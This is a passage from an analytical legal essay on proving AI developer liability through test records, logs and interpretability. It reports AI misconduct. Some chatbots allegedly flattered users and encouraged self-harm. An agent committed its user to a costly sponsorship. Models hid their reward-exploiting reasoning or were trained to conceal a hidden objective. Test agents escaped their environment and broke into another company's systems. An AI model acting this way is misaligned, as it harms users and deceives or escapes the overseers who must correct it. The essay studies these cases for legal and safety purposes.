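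On August 26, 2025, the day the parents first sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that it had learned this "over time". The parents' lawyers treat this as an admission that the company knew of the flaw and concealed it. The statement shows that the company knew by August, but the parents will need dated test results or messages to prove that it knew by April.

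The parents also blame written instructions. They allege that five days before the May 2024 release, OpenAI replaced a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm with guidance to keep the conversation going and make the user feel heard, while not encouraging self-harm. They allege that it relaxed its rules again in February 2025. Because these were explicit decisions, the parents do not have to look for them in the model's weights. They can ask whether anyone tested the effect of each change before adopting it. OpenAI could reply that abruptly refusing to talk to a suicidal person is also dangerous, which may be why it changed the rule. Comparing the model's behavior under the old and new instructions would be the best evidence for either side.

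OpenAI also disputes causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that Adam's full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. It also said that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The repeated referrals suggest that the model's safety training often worked. But a model can recommend a helpline many times and still give a harmful reply later, so the referrals do not disprove the complaint that it became unreliable as conversations grew longer. No court has decided which account is correct.

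### The coordinated California cases

The Raine case is now part of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, California Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The Raines and the bank that represents Suzanne Adams's estate opposed coordination, while OpenAI supported it. San Francisco Superior Court granted the request in February 2026 and paused all 12 cases until a trial judge could take over. The court barred new discovery motions during the pause but required the parties to keep discussing existing disputes over documents. Such a pause can hurt claimants who depend on internal test results.

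Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* counted 19 suits in the proceeding when Lanier was appointed. By December 1 it had grown to 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI has argued in its filings that ChatGPT is a service. If the judge agrees and the strict liability claims fail, evidence of what the company tested and knew will matter even more.

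Coordinating the cases should make that evidence cheaper to obtain, because one team of experts can now examine the test records on behalf of many families. The lawyers who requested coordination said that the original cases involved the same product, and even the same version, and that discovery would cover terabytes of data. In all of those cases, they alleged that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing.

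But the relevant history of testing differs between claims. Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old Lebanese boy whose family recently joined the proceeding, died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. By then, OpenAI had publicly described the sycophantic update and the weakness of its safeguards in long conversations. The Habib family should therefore find it easier to prove that the company knew of the danger. They may find it harder to prove that the company did too little about it, because OpenAI had also had a year to add tests and safeguards. The relevant test results in their case are those for the version Mathias was using in early 2026.

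What the company knew matters even more for claims based on a California criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Four of the first eight cases also allege negligence per se under that statute, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. A missing test might show that OpenAI should have known how its model would behave, but it would not show that anyone acted deliberately.

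### The attorneys general's suits

State governments have begun to use the same kind of evidence. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June, alleging that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

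AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reported that the eight states accuse OpenAI of violating consumer protection laws. They mainly allege that the company told the public its products were safe when they were not. They also say that it hurried from one release to the next without enough safety testing, even though whistleblowers had warned of the dangers, and that it used sycophancy to keep people engaged. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

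A state suing over misleading statements generally does not have to prove that a careless decision caused a particular death. The state compares what the company said with what the company knew. A failed test would be powerful evidence if the company was advertising the model as safe at the time. The lack of a test could also help the state, because a company that claims to have tested a product thoroughly implies that it looked for the obvious dangers.

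OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This response resembles its successful defense in *Walters*, where an expert's testimony about industry-leading efforts went unchallenged. The argument is less persuasive against a charge of deception, because a company can be safer than its competitors and still exaggerate how safe it is.

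Even if the states' suits fail, their investigations could help private claimants. Attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 on behalf of 42 states, asking for information about sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged. If test results from that investigation become public, the families in San Francisco will know what to ask for. They would still have to prove breach and causation themselves, because proof that a company misled the public about a product does not prove that it made the product carelessly.

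### Evaluators inside the companies

In most of these disputes, the company that ran the tests also decided what to record, but two developers have recently let outsiders watch. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

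An evaluator with this kind of access could keep a dated record of which tests a company ran, which results its managers saw, what they decided and what the evaluator advised. If an evaluator had told OpenAI in April 2025 that the new version of GPT-4o needed a test for sycophancy, the company could not later have described the warning as a vague feeling about tone. A developer could benefit too, because a jury is more likely to believe that a model passed its tests if an independent observer watched them.

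A claimant would want the evaluator's notes and emails as well as its published report. An agreement that lets a company redact a report does not by itself prevent a court from ordering disclosure of the full version, although a judge may restrict who can see trade secrets. Evaluators might respond by writing less down, or by asking the developer to cover the cost of any lawsuits against them.

The scope of each agreement will determine how useful the records are in an injury case. An evaluator studying whether a model might escape human control could spend months inside a company without examining how the model responds to a lonely teenager. The developer could then cite the evaluator's presence as evidence of general care, but it could not claim that an independent party had checked for the danger that caused the injury.

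## What logs can show about the harmful event

To prove what a model did to a particular person, a claimant needs a log, a record that software makes automatically while somebody uses it. Test results only describe how the model behaved with testers. Without a log, the claimant may be unable to prove that the harmful behavior happened at all, though a log does not show who was careless in making the model.

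### What a useful log contains

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a March 2026 New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a 24,000 Swiss franc (roughly $31,000) corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

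A log would need more than Heyneman's own messages to explain what went wrong. It should also identify the exact model version and contain the system instructions, the agent's outputs and its tool calls, which are the commands an agent uses to operate other software, such as an email account. It should include scores from any safety filters (separate programs that rate messages for danger) and record human interventions, such as a click on an "approve" button. If the agent had a memory or looked up documents, the log should preserve what it retrieved. Every entry also needs a timestamp.

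The outputs and tool calls prove that the behavior happened. The system instructions help show whether the agent learned it. If the deployer had told the agent to accept any sponsorship offer, Heyneman could blame a written instruction and would not need to investigate the training.

Filter scores can prove that warning signs were visible early enough to act on. The complaint by Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company never stopped a conversation. If no employee read those scores, OpenAI could deny that it actually knew of the danger. But the family could argue that it had constructive knowledge, because a company that builds a system to detect danger should monitor the results. OpenAI's best defense would be evidence that the filter flagged too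 many harmless conversations for staff to follow up every flag.

### Connecting the behavior to the injury

The claimant must also prove that the behavior contributed to the harm. This is easiest when an agent acts directly. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent moves a heart patient down the surgery waiting list, and the patient dies. The log shows the change, and the hospital's other records may show when the operation would otherwise have happened. A doctor can then testify on whether the delay caused the death.

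When a chatbot influences a person, the log shows only what that person read and typed. It could show that Soelberg received a reply confirming his suspicions an hour before he acted, but not what he would have done without it. The Adams heirs would have a stronger case if he had repeated ChatGPT's reasoning to other people, or if his suspicions had grown noticeably after particular replies. They would also need evidence from outside the log, such as medical records and testimony from people who knew him before he used the chatbot. They do not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause, because California judges tell jurors that the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, and an existing illness can be another.

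Logs can also show that a user or deployer changed what happened. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that he had turned on the self-driving software, the Associated Press (2026) reported. He had, but the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), said data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. A log that recorded only whether self-driving was on would have made the driver's account look complete because it would have left out the override. The fuller log still does not show why he pressed the pedal.

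### Replaying the conversation

An expert may try to reproduce a harmful reply by giving the model the same prompt again. A harmless answer does not prove the log is wrong, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word (or part of a word) and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. One different word early in a reply can change everything after it.

Turning off this random choice does not always make a model's answers repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported giving an open model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and getting 80 different answers. The number of other requests the server was handling affected the order of its arithmetic, which caused tiny rounding differences that sometimes changed a word.

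The developer may also have changed the model, the system instructions or the filters since the event. The expert may lack context too. For example, a reply that came after four months of conversation, with many personal details stored in memory, may be impossible to reproduce from the last message alone.

Running the model repeatedly solves the problem of randomness in its outputs, provided that somebody preserved the model version and the full context. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which would make this kind of test possible years later.

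Suppose an expert restores the version that the user talked to, supplies everything the model had in front of it before the harmful reply, and generates that reply 1,000 times. If 140 of the replies endorse the user's delusion, the estimated rate is 14%, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The expert then removes one thing, such as an instruction to be warm and agreeable, and runs the test again. If the rate falls to 2%, the instruction accounts for about 12 of every 14 harmful replies:

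(14% − 2%) / 14% ≈ 86%

This is good evidence that the reply would probably not have happened without the instruction. It is much stronger than the evidence from a single attempt to reproduce the reply, whether that attempt succeeds or fails.

But the test holds the earlier conversation fixed. If the developer had never included the instruction, the model would have written different replies in the first week and the user would have answered differently. By the fourth month, they might have been discussing something else. An expert can have another model play the user from the start, but the other side will point out that a simulated user is not the person who was hurt.

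### Whether to believe a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering or acting, and a log may include this text. If Heyneman's agent had written that he would lose his chance unless it accepted the offer at once, a juror might treat the sentence as a confession. But training mostly rewards a model for its final answer, and does not guarantee that the written reasoning describes what produced that answer.

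For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, they trained models in six settings that rewarded choosing a wrong answer the hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

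The second experiment is especially relevant to a claim about learned behavior because the models had picked up a habit in training and their reasoning almost never revealed it. A developer therefore proves little by showing that its model's reasoning contains no sign of a bad motive.

Incriminating reasoning deserves more weight, because models have not been good at manipulating their written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed instructions about how to write its reasoning only 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for its final answers. Newer models may be better at controlling their reasoning. An expert can also test whether a suspicious sentence contributed to the harmful action by deleting it and letting the model continue from that point many times. If the action becomes much rarer, the sentence probably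 contributed to it.

Some companies show users only a summary of the reasoning, written by another model. A claimant should ask for the original.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A fatal Tesla crash in Florida shows how much can depend on a log and how easily a claimant can lose it. On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a young couple standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

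*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by the Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui, explains that the car's computer compiled a "collision snapshot" of what the cameras detected, sent it to Tesla within moments, and marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice for Teslas. About two months later, a police investigator took the computer to a Tesla service center for help, but left with a thumb drive of data that the technician told him was corrupted.

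The claimants asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using two identification numbers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the claimants obtained the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed turning it on to see what it held, but the claimants' technical consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

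Both sides claimed that the data helped them. A video made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and planning a path straight through the Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, while the claimants' lawyer argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending. At 62 mph a car travels about 91 feet per second, so a warning at 170 feet would have given McGee less than two seconds. The claimants also said that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which would have given him nearly four. The log could not establish how to divide responsibility between a driver who was not looking and a car that did not warn him.

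The claimants asked Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida to punish Tesla by entering judgment against it, or at least by treating Autopilot as defective. She refused in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate the data, but found too little evidence that it had deliberately hidden or tried to destroy anything. She also noted that the delay had not damaged the claimants' case, since they now had the data three months before trial. Recovering the snapshot had therefore weakened their argument for a harsher penalty, and she ordered Tesla to pay only the fees and costs reasonably related to producing and testing the data.

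The missing data still came up at the trial, where a Tesla software engineer could not explain what had happened to it, according to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had settled separately, and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. An anonymous person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably influenced the verdict significantly. That is plausible, but the jurors did not have to explain their reasons.

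Only the claims of defective design and failure to warn went to trial in *Benavides*, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). The claimants had pleaded both as strict liability, so the case is not a precedent for negligence. Their main theories were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. People made those decisions, so the case did not depend on learned behavior, and the claimants did not have to find out why trained software had planned a path through a parked car.

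Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and several groups filed supporting briefs in July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the car industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

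### Preserving logs and penalizing their loss

The *Benavides* claimants could recover the snapshot because the police had kept the car's computer. Someone injured through a chatbot usually has no second copy of the record. Soelberg had posted videos of himself scrolling through some of his conversations with ChatGPT, but according to the Adams suit, OpenAI declined to give the estate the full history.

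A claimant's lawyer should therefore write to the company as soon as possible and ask it to preserve the logs. The request should cover the conversation, the model version, the system instructions and the contents of any memory. Otherwise the company might keep a complete transcript but delete everything else an expert would need to replay the conversation. If the company refuses, the lawyer can ask a judge for a preservation order.

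In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic evidence that a party should have preserved is lost because the party did not take reasonable steps to keep it. If other evidence cannot replace what is missing and the loss hurts the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavorable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A company whose servers automatically deleted a chat after 30 days would probably avoid those two penalties, unless it kept the deletion running to get rid of evidence.

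Judges do use the harsher penalties when they find intent, though not always. In an unrelated case that Midpage summarizes, a magistrate judge recommended sanctions that would end the case after finding that the defendants had deliberately wiped data. Tesla received a harsher finding in a separate wrongful death case in Florida, where Judge Michael A. Robinson ruled in October 2025 that the company had "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" for two court orders. He ordered it only to pay fees and costs, according to Electrek (2025).

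The San Francisco families are in state court, where Rule 37(e) does not apply. California's Evidence Code lets jurors consider a party's willful suppression of evidence when deciding what to infer against that party. That provision also requires deliberate conduct, so an accidental loss may leave the families with a gap they cannot fill.

Keeping every log would also put users' privacy at risk, because chat logs contain some of the most private things people write. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the suit. Its obligation to save new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million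 conversations with identifying details removed.

A claimant in an injury case can usually justify a request limited to one person's conversations. But proving that a developer knew of a danger may require other users' conversations, and those users have not agreed to share them. A judge could order the developer to search for similar conversations and produce a sample with the names removed, which only the lawyers and experts may read. Even without names, a long and detailed conversation about family life may still reveal who wrote it.

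### The EU's logging rules

The EU AI Act will require companies to keep logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide whether people can get credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, which is roughly the developer, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods.

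The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They now start on December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

These rules would not have helped much in the cases described so far. A general-purpose chatbot does not become a high-risk system merely because a user confides in it. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short for a lawsuit, since the *Benavides* claimants first requested the crash data four years after the crash. For most systems, Article 12 sets out the purposes of logs but doesn't list what they must contain. A company could comply by recording when its system rejected a job applicant, without recording the prompt and model version that an expert would need to reproduce the decision.

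### Dividing responsibility from the log

Yao wants courts to use logs for much more than proving what happened. The proposal concerns agents and relies on a "stateful interaction log", a complete record, with times, of the user's inputs, the agent's outputs, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and changes in the system's state. A court would find the step that caused the harm and use the log to answer four questions about it:

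1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects other people, without asking for confirmation?

In the Davos case, Heyneman had set a goal, and the sponsorship was a way to pursue it. Yao would compare Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for how the contractor does the job. The developer or deployer could be liable for letting the agent make large financial commitments without a spending limit or confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to sign contracts, he might share the blame.

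When nothing in the log connects the harmful step to the user's goal, Yao compares the agent to an employee who abandons the job for their own purposes, which the law calls a "frolic". An employer is not liable for a frolic, so the user would not be liable either. Yao would instead hold the developer strictly liable for designing a system that could drift in this way. The comparison supports releasing the user from liability, but the developer's liability depends entirely on the separate argument that the design was defective.

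The four questions work well for an agent that sends emails and spends money, because its tool calls clearly record what it did. They work less well for conversations. Yao applies them to a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging self-harm, and concludes that the chatbot replaced the user's goal with another. But if Soelberg asked ChatGPT whether his mother was spying on him and it said yes, the reply answered his question, so a court could as easily decide that the chatbot had pursued his goal badly. A model's written reasoning may not settle the matter, because the Anthropic experiments show that a model can omit what influenced it.

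Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that the company most likely to be liable usually controls the log. Yao suggests treating poor logging as evidence of a defective design, and letting courts draw an inference against the company or make it prove it was not responsible. This goes further than Rule 37(e), which covers evidence a party lost but not evidence it never recorded. A claimant could use part of the idea in an ordinary negligence case by arguing that a reasonable developer would not let an agent spend a customer's money without recording what the agent agreed to buy.

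## What examining a model's internals can add

A log records a model's words, and a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. An expert can also use interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a model when it produces an output. With the right version of ChatGPT and a complete log, an expert for the Adams heirs could check what changed inside the model as its replies to Soelberg became more agreeable, and whether the change affected what it wrote.

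### Reading and changing activations

A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model combines them with the input text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of temporary numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Even if a log does not contain the activations, an expert can recreate them by running the logged conversation through the same weights. This avoids the main difficulty with replaying a conversation, because the expert feeds in the words the model actually wrote instead of asking it to write new ones.

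The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier. An expert might collect activations from 500 replies that humor a delusion and 500 that question it, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also sorts new replies correctly, the activations contain information about the difference. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may be detecting an incidental difference, such as reply length.

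A probe finds only what the expert thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is more open-ended because nobody decides beforehand what it should look for. It is a second model that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a very large catalog. Each item, called a feature, corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the activations. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and then name it, so the name is their interpretation.

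To find out whether a feature affects behavior, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. If a positive α makes a normal model endorse delusions and a negative α makes a faulty model stop endorsing them, the feature has a causal effect on the behavior. Because a strong enough push in almost any direction will make a model write nonsense, a careful expert limits α and repeats the test with random directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* treats the random-direction control as mandatory.

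### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used these methods to study the causes of emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad answers about code and eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

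The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They gave 44 test prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, selected 1,000 features that had become more active, and steered the model with each one. They narrowed these to ten that strongly controlled the misbehavior. The strongest was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

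A claimant would be especially interested in the experiments that mixed good and bad training examples. Ordinary tests detected misalignment when 25% of the health examples were bad, or 75% of the code examples. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the same tests still gave a misalignment score of zero.

### What such a finding can prove

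Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on health advice, some of it bad, and releases it after it passes the usual tests. The model later urges a customer to do something illegal and dangerous. An expert finds that the toxic persona feature is more active in the released version than in the original, and that subtracting it makes the harmful reply much rarer. The claimant has evidence of a mechanism that connects the training to the injury. If the company did not change the weights after release, the mechanism was present before anyone was hurt.

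The finding could also help to prove breach, by showing that an easy check was available. Once a company has a sparse autoencoder, comparing two versions of a model on 44 prompts takes little work. Wang and colleagues could tell their misaligned models from the others with a single prompt. Building the autoencoder takes more work, but OpenAI had one for GPT-4o by June 2025. A small firm that fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API would not normally have been able to see the activations, so a court could hardly blame it for omitting the check.

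The company could reply that the OpenAI researchers already knew what they were looking for. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that the misbehavior was easy to reproduce and followed brief fine-tuning. A longer and more varied training run might change so many features that no single one stands out. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm were still among the 100 features that had increased most. An engineer could read 100 features fairly quickly, but would have to recognize which ones were dangerous.

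The activations don't show what anyone at the company thought. The feature could have been active on the day of release while every employee believed the model was safe, so the claimant still needs other evidence of actual or constructive knowledge.

A research paper can provide some of this evidence. Wang and colleagues also report that a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI kept for internal evaluations, recommended suicide to users unprompted. Adam Raine did not use that version, and the researchers describe the behavior as previously unknown. But his parents could ask when OpenAI first saw the behavior and whether anyone then checked the public version for it.

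### Persona vectors

Later in the summer of 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published a method that does not need an autoencoder. It starts with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model turns the description into instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it, and the model under study answers the same questions under both. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers:

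v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

Researchers can subtract this vector to suppress the trait, or monitor it while people use the model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The further fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a persona vector, the more the model tended to show that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. The researchers could also identify risky data before training by measuring how much further each example's answer pointed along the vector than the model's own answer did. Examples with a large difference tended to push the model toward the trait, including some that looked harmless. For instance, requests for romantic role-play could promote sycophancy even when a language model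 used to check the data had not flagged them.

An expert for the Adams heirs could use this method on the answers that ChatGPT users gave a thumbs-up, if OpenAI kept them. A high sycophancy score would support the theory that training on the ratings made the model flatter users. An expert may use current science to explain a past event, so the method could help prove causation. It would do little to prove breach, because the method became public only shortly before Suzanne Adams died.

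### Anthropic's auditing exercise

Chen's team knew which traits it wanted to measure. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an exercise in which investigators had to find a hidden flaw without knowing what it was. The researchers gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, according to *Diff Mining* (2026). One was that a recipe scores higher if it includes chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The model's hidden objective was to please reward models by acting on these beliefs, and further training taught it to conceal that objective.

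*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which could use the model only through an API, failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this contrast as evidence that access matters.

A claimant could cite the exercise when asking a judge to order disclosure of the weights, but it is weak evidence. Only one team worked without the weights, and it also lacked the data, so the result does not show which of the two mattered. An investigator with the training documents might not need the weights, and could search the documents for strange claims about chocolate instead.

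Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They planted 14 kinds of hidden behavior in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate each one with different tools. The agent made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% of the time with the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from about 40% to 47% in one group of models and made almost no difference in another.

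One of the planted behaviors was deferring to users, which is close to what the Adams heirs allege. The agent found it in 17 of 64 investigations by chatting, and in 41 of 64 when it could read summaries of longer automated test conversations.

A claimant's expert should therefore ask for the weights and training data but expect to spend much of the time prompting the model. The expert's task is also easier than the agent's was, because the claimant already knows what the model did to the injured person. The expert can use the internal tools mainly to investigate why.

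### How much access an expert needs

Developers will object that their weights are trade secrets, but a court may be able to limit what they must disclose. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, and varied how many layers the probes could read. Access to one layer of activations was crucial, but more layers added little. A judge could therefore start by ordering the company to supply activations from one layer. Steering would require more access because the expert has to run an altered model, but the expert could do this on the company's own computers.

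Outsiders without a court order may get much less access. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

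The blogger Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the researchers relied on about 1,300 transcripts and that their 91-page report never uses the word "activation". OpenAI had told them that the model was not available to its own researchers either. If the model in an injury case is also unavailable, the transcripts may survive, but no expert will be able to recreate the activations. The claimant should therefore ask the company to preserve the weights themselves, not just a record of which version it used.

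### Doubts among interpretability researchers

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how those components interact. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that the team had shifted toward safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and the team has had more success translating activations into ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to train a model to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

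Google DeepMind's team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and can study them without first using a sparse autoencoder.

A defense lawyer would surely read Anthropic's statement to a jury. It would be a good answer to an expert who claimed to have fully explained why ChatGPT wrote a particular reply, but a weaker one to a narrow claim about one feature. An expert can spend months on one known reply and use steering to check the result, whereas a monitor has to catch misbehavior that nobody predicted, among an enormous number of conversations.

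Lindsey also writes that developers increasingly need interpretability to investigate misbehavior. One of the team's recent projects concerned UK AI Security Institute tests in which the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its assigned task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the incident. A company that uses interpretability tools to investigate its own incidents would have trouble persuading a judge that the tools are worthless.

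### Whether a judge would admit the finding

In federal court, the judge decides whether an expert's testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts had treated these requirements as questions for the jury, so a 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the expert must show the judge that they are more likely than not met. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges also consider whether the method has been tested and published, what its error rate is and whether other experts accept it. The testimony must also fit the case, meaning it must help resolve something the parties dispute.

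In the health-advice example, the claimant's expert would testify that fine-tuning had activated the toxic persona feature and that the feature contributed to the harmful reply. This testimony should easily meet the testing requirement, because steering is an experiment that the company's expert can repeat. The claimant's expert could strengthen the testimony by showing that steering in random directions had no similar effect.

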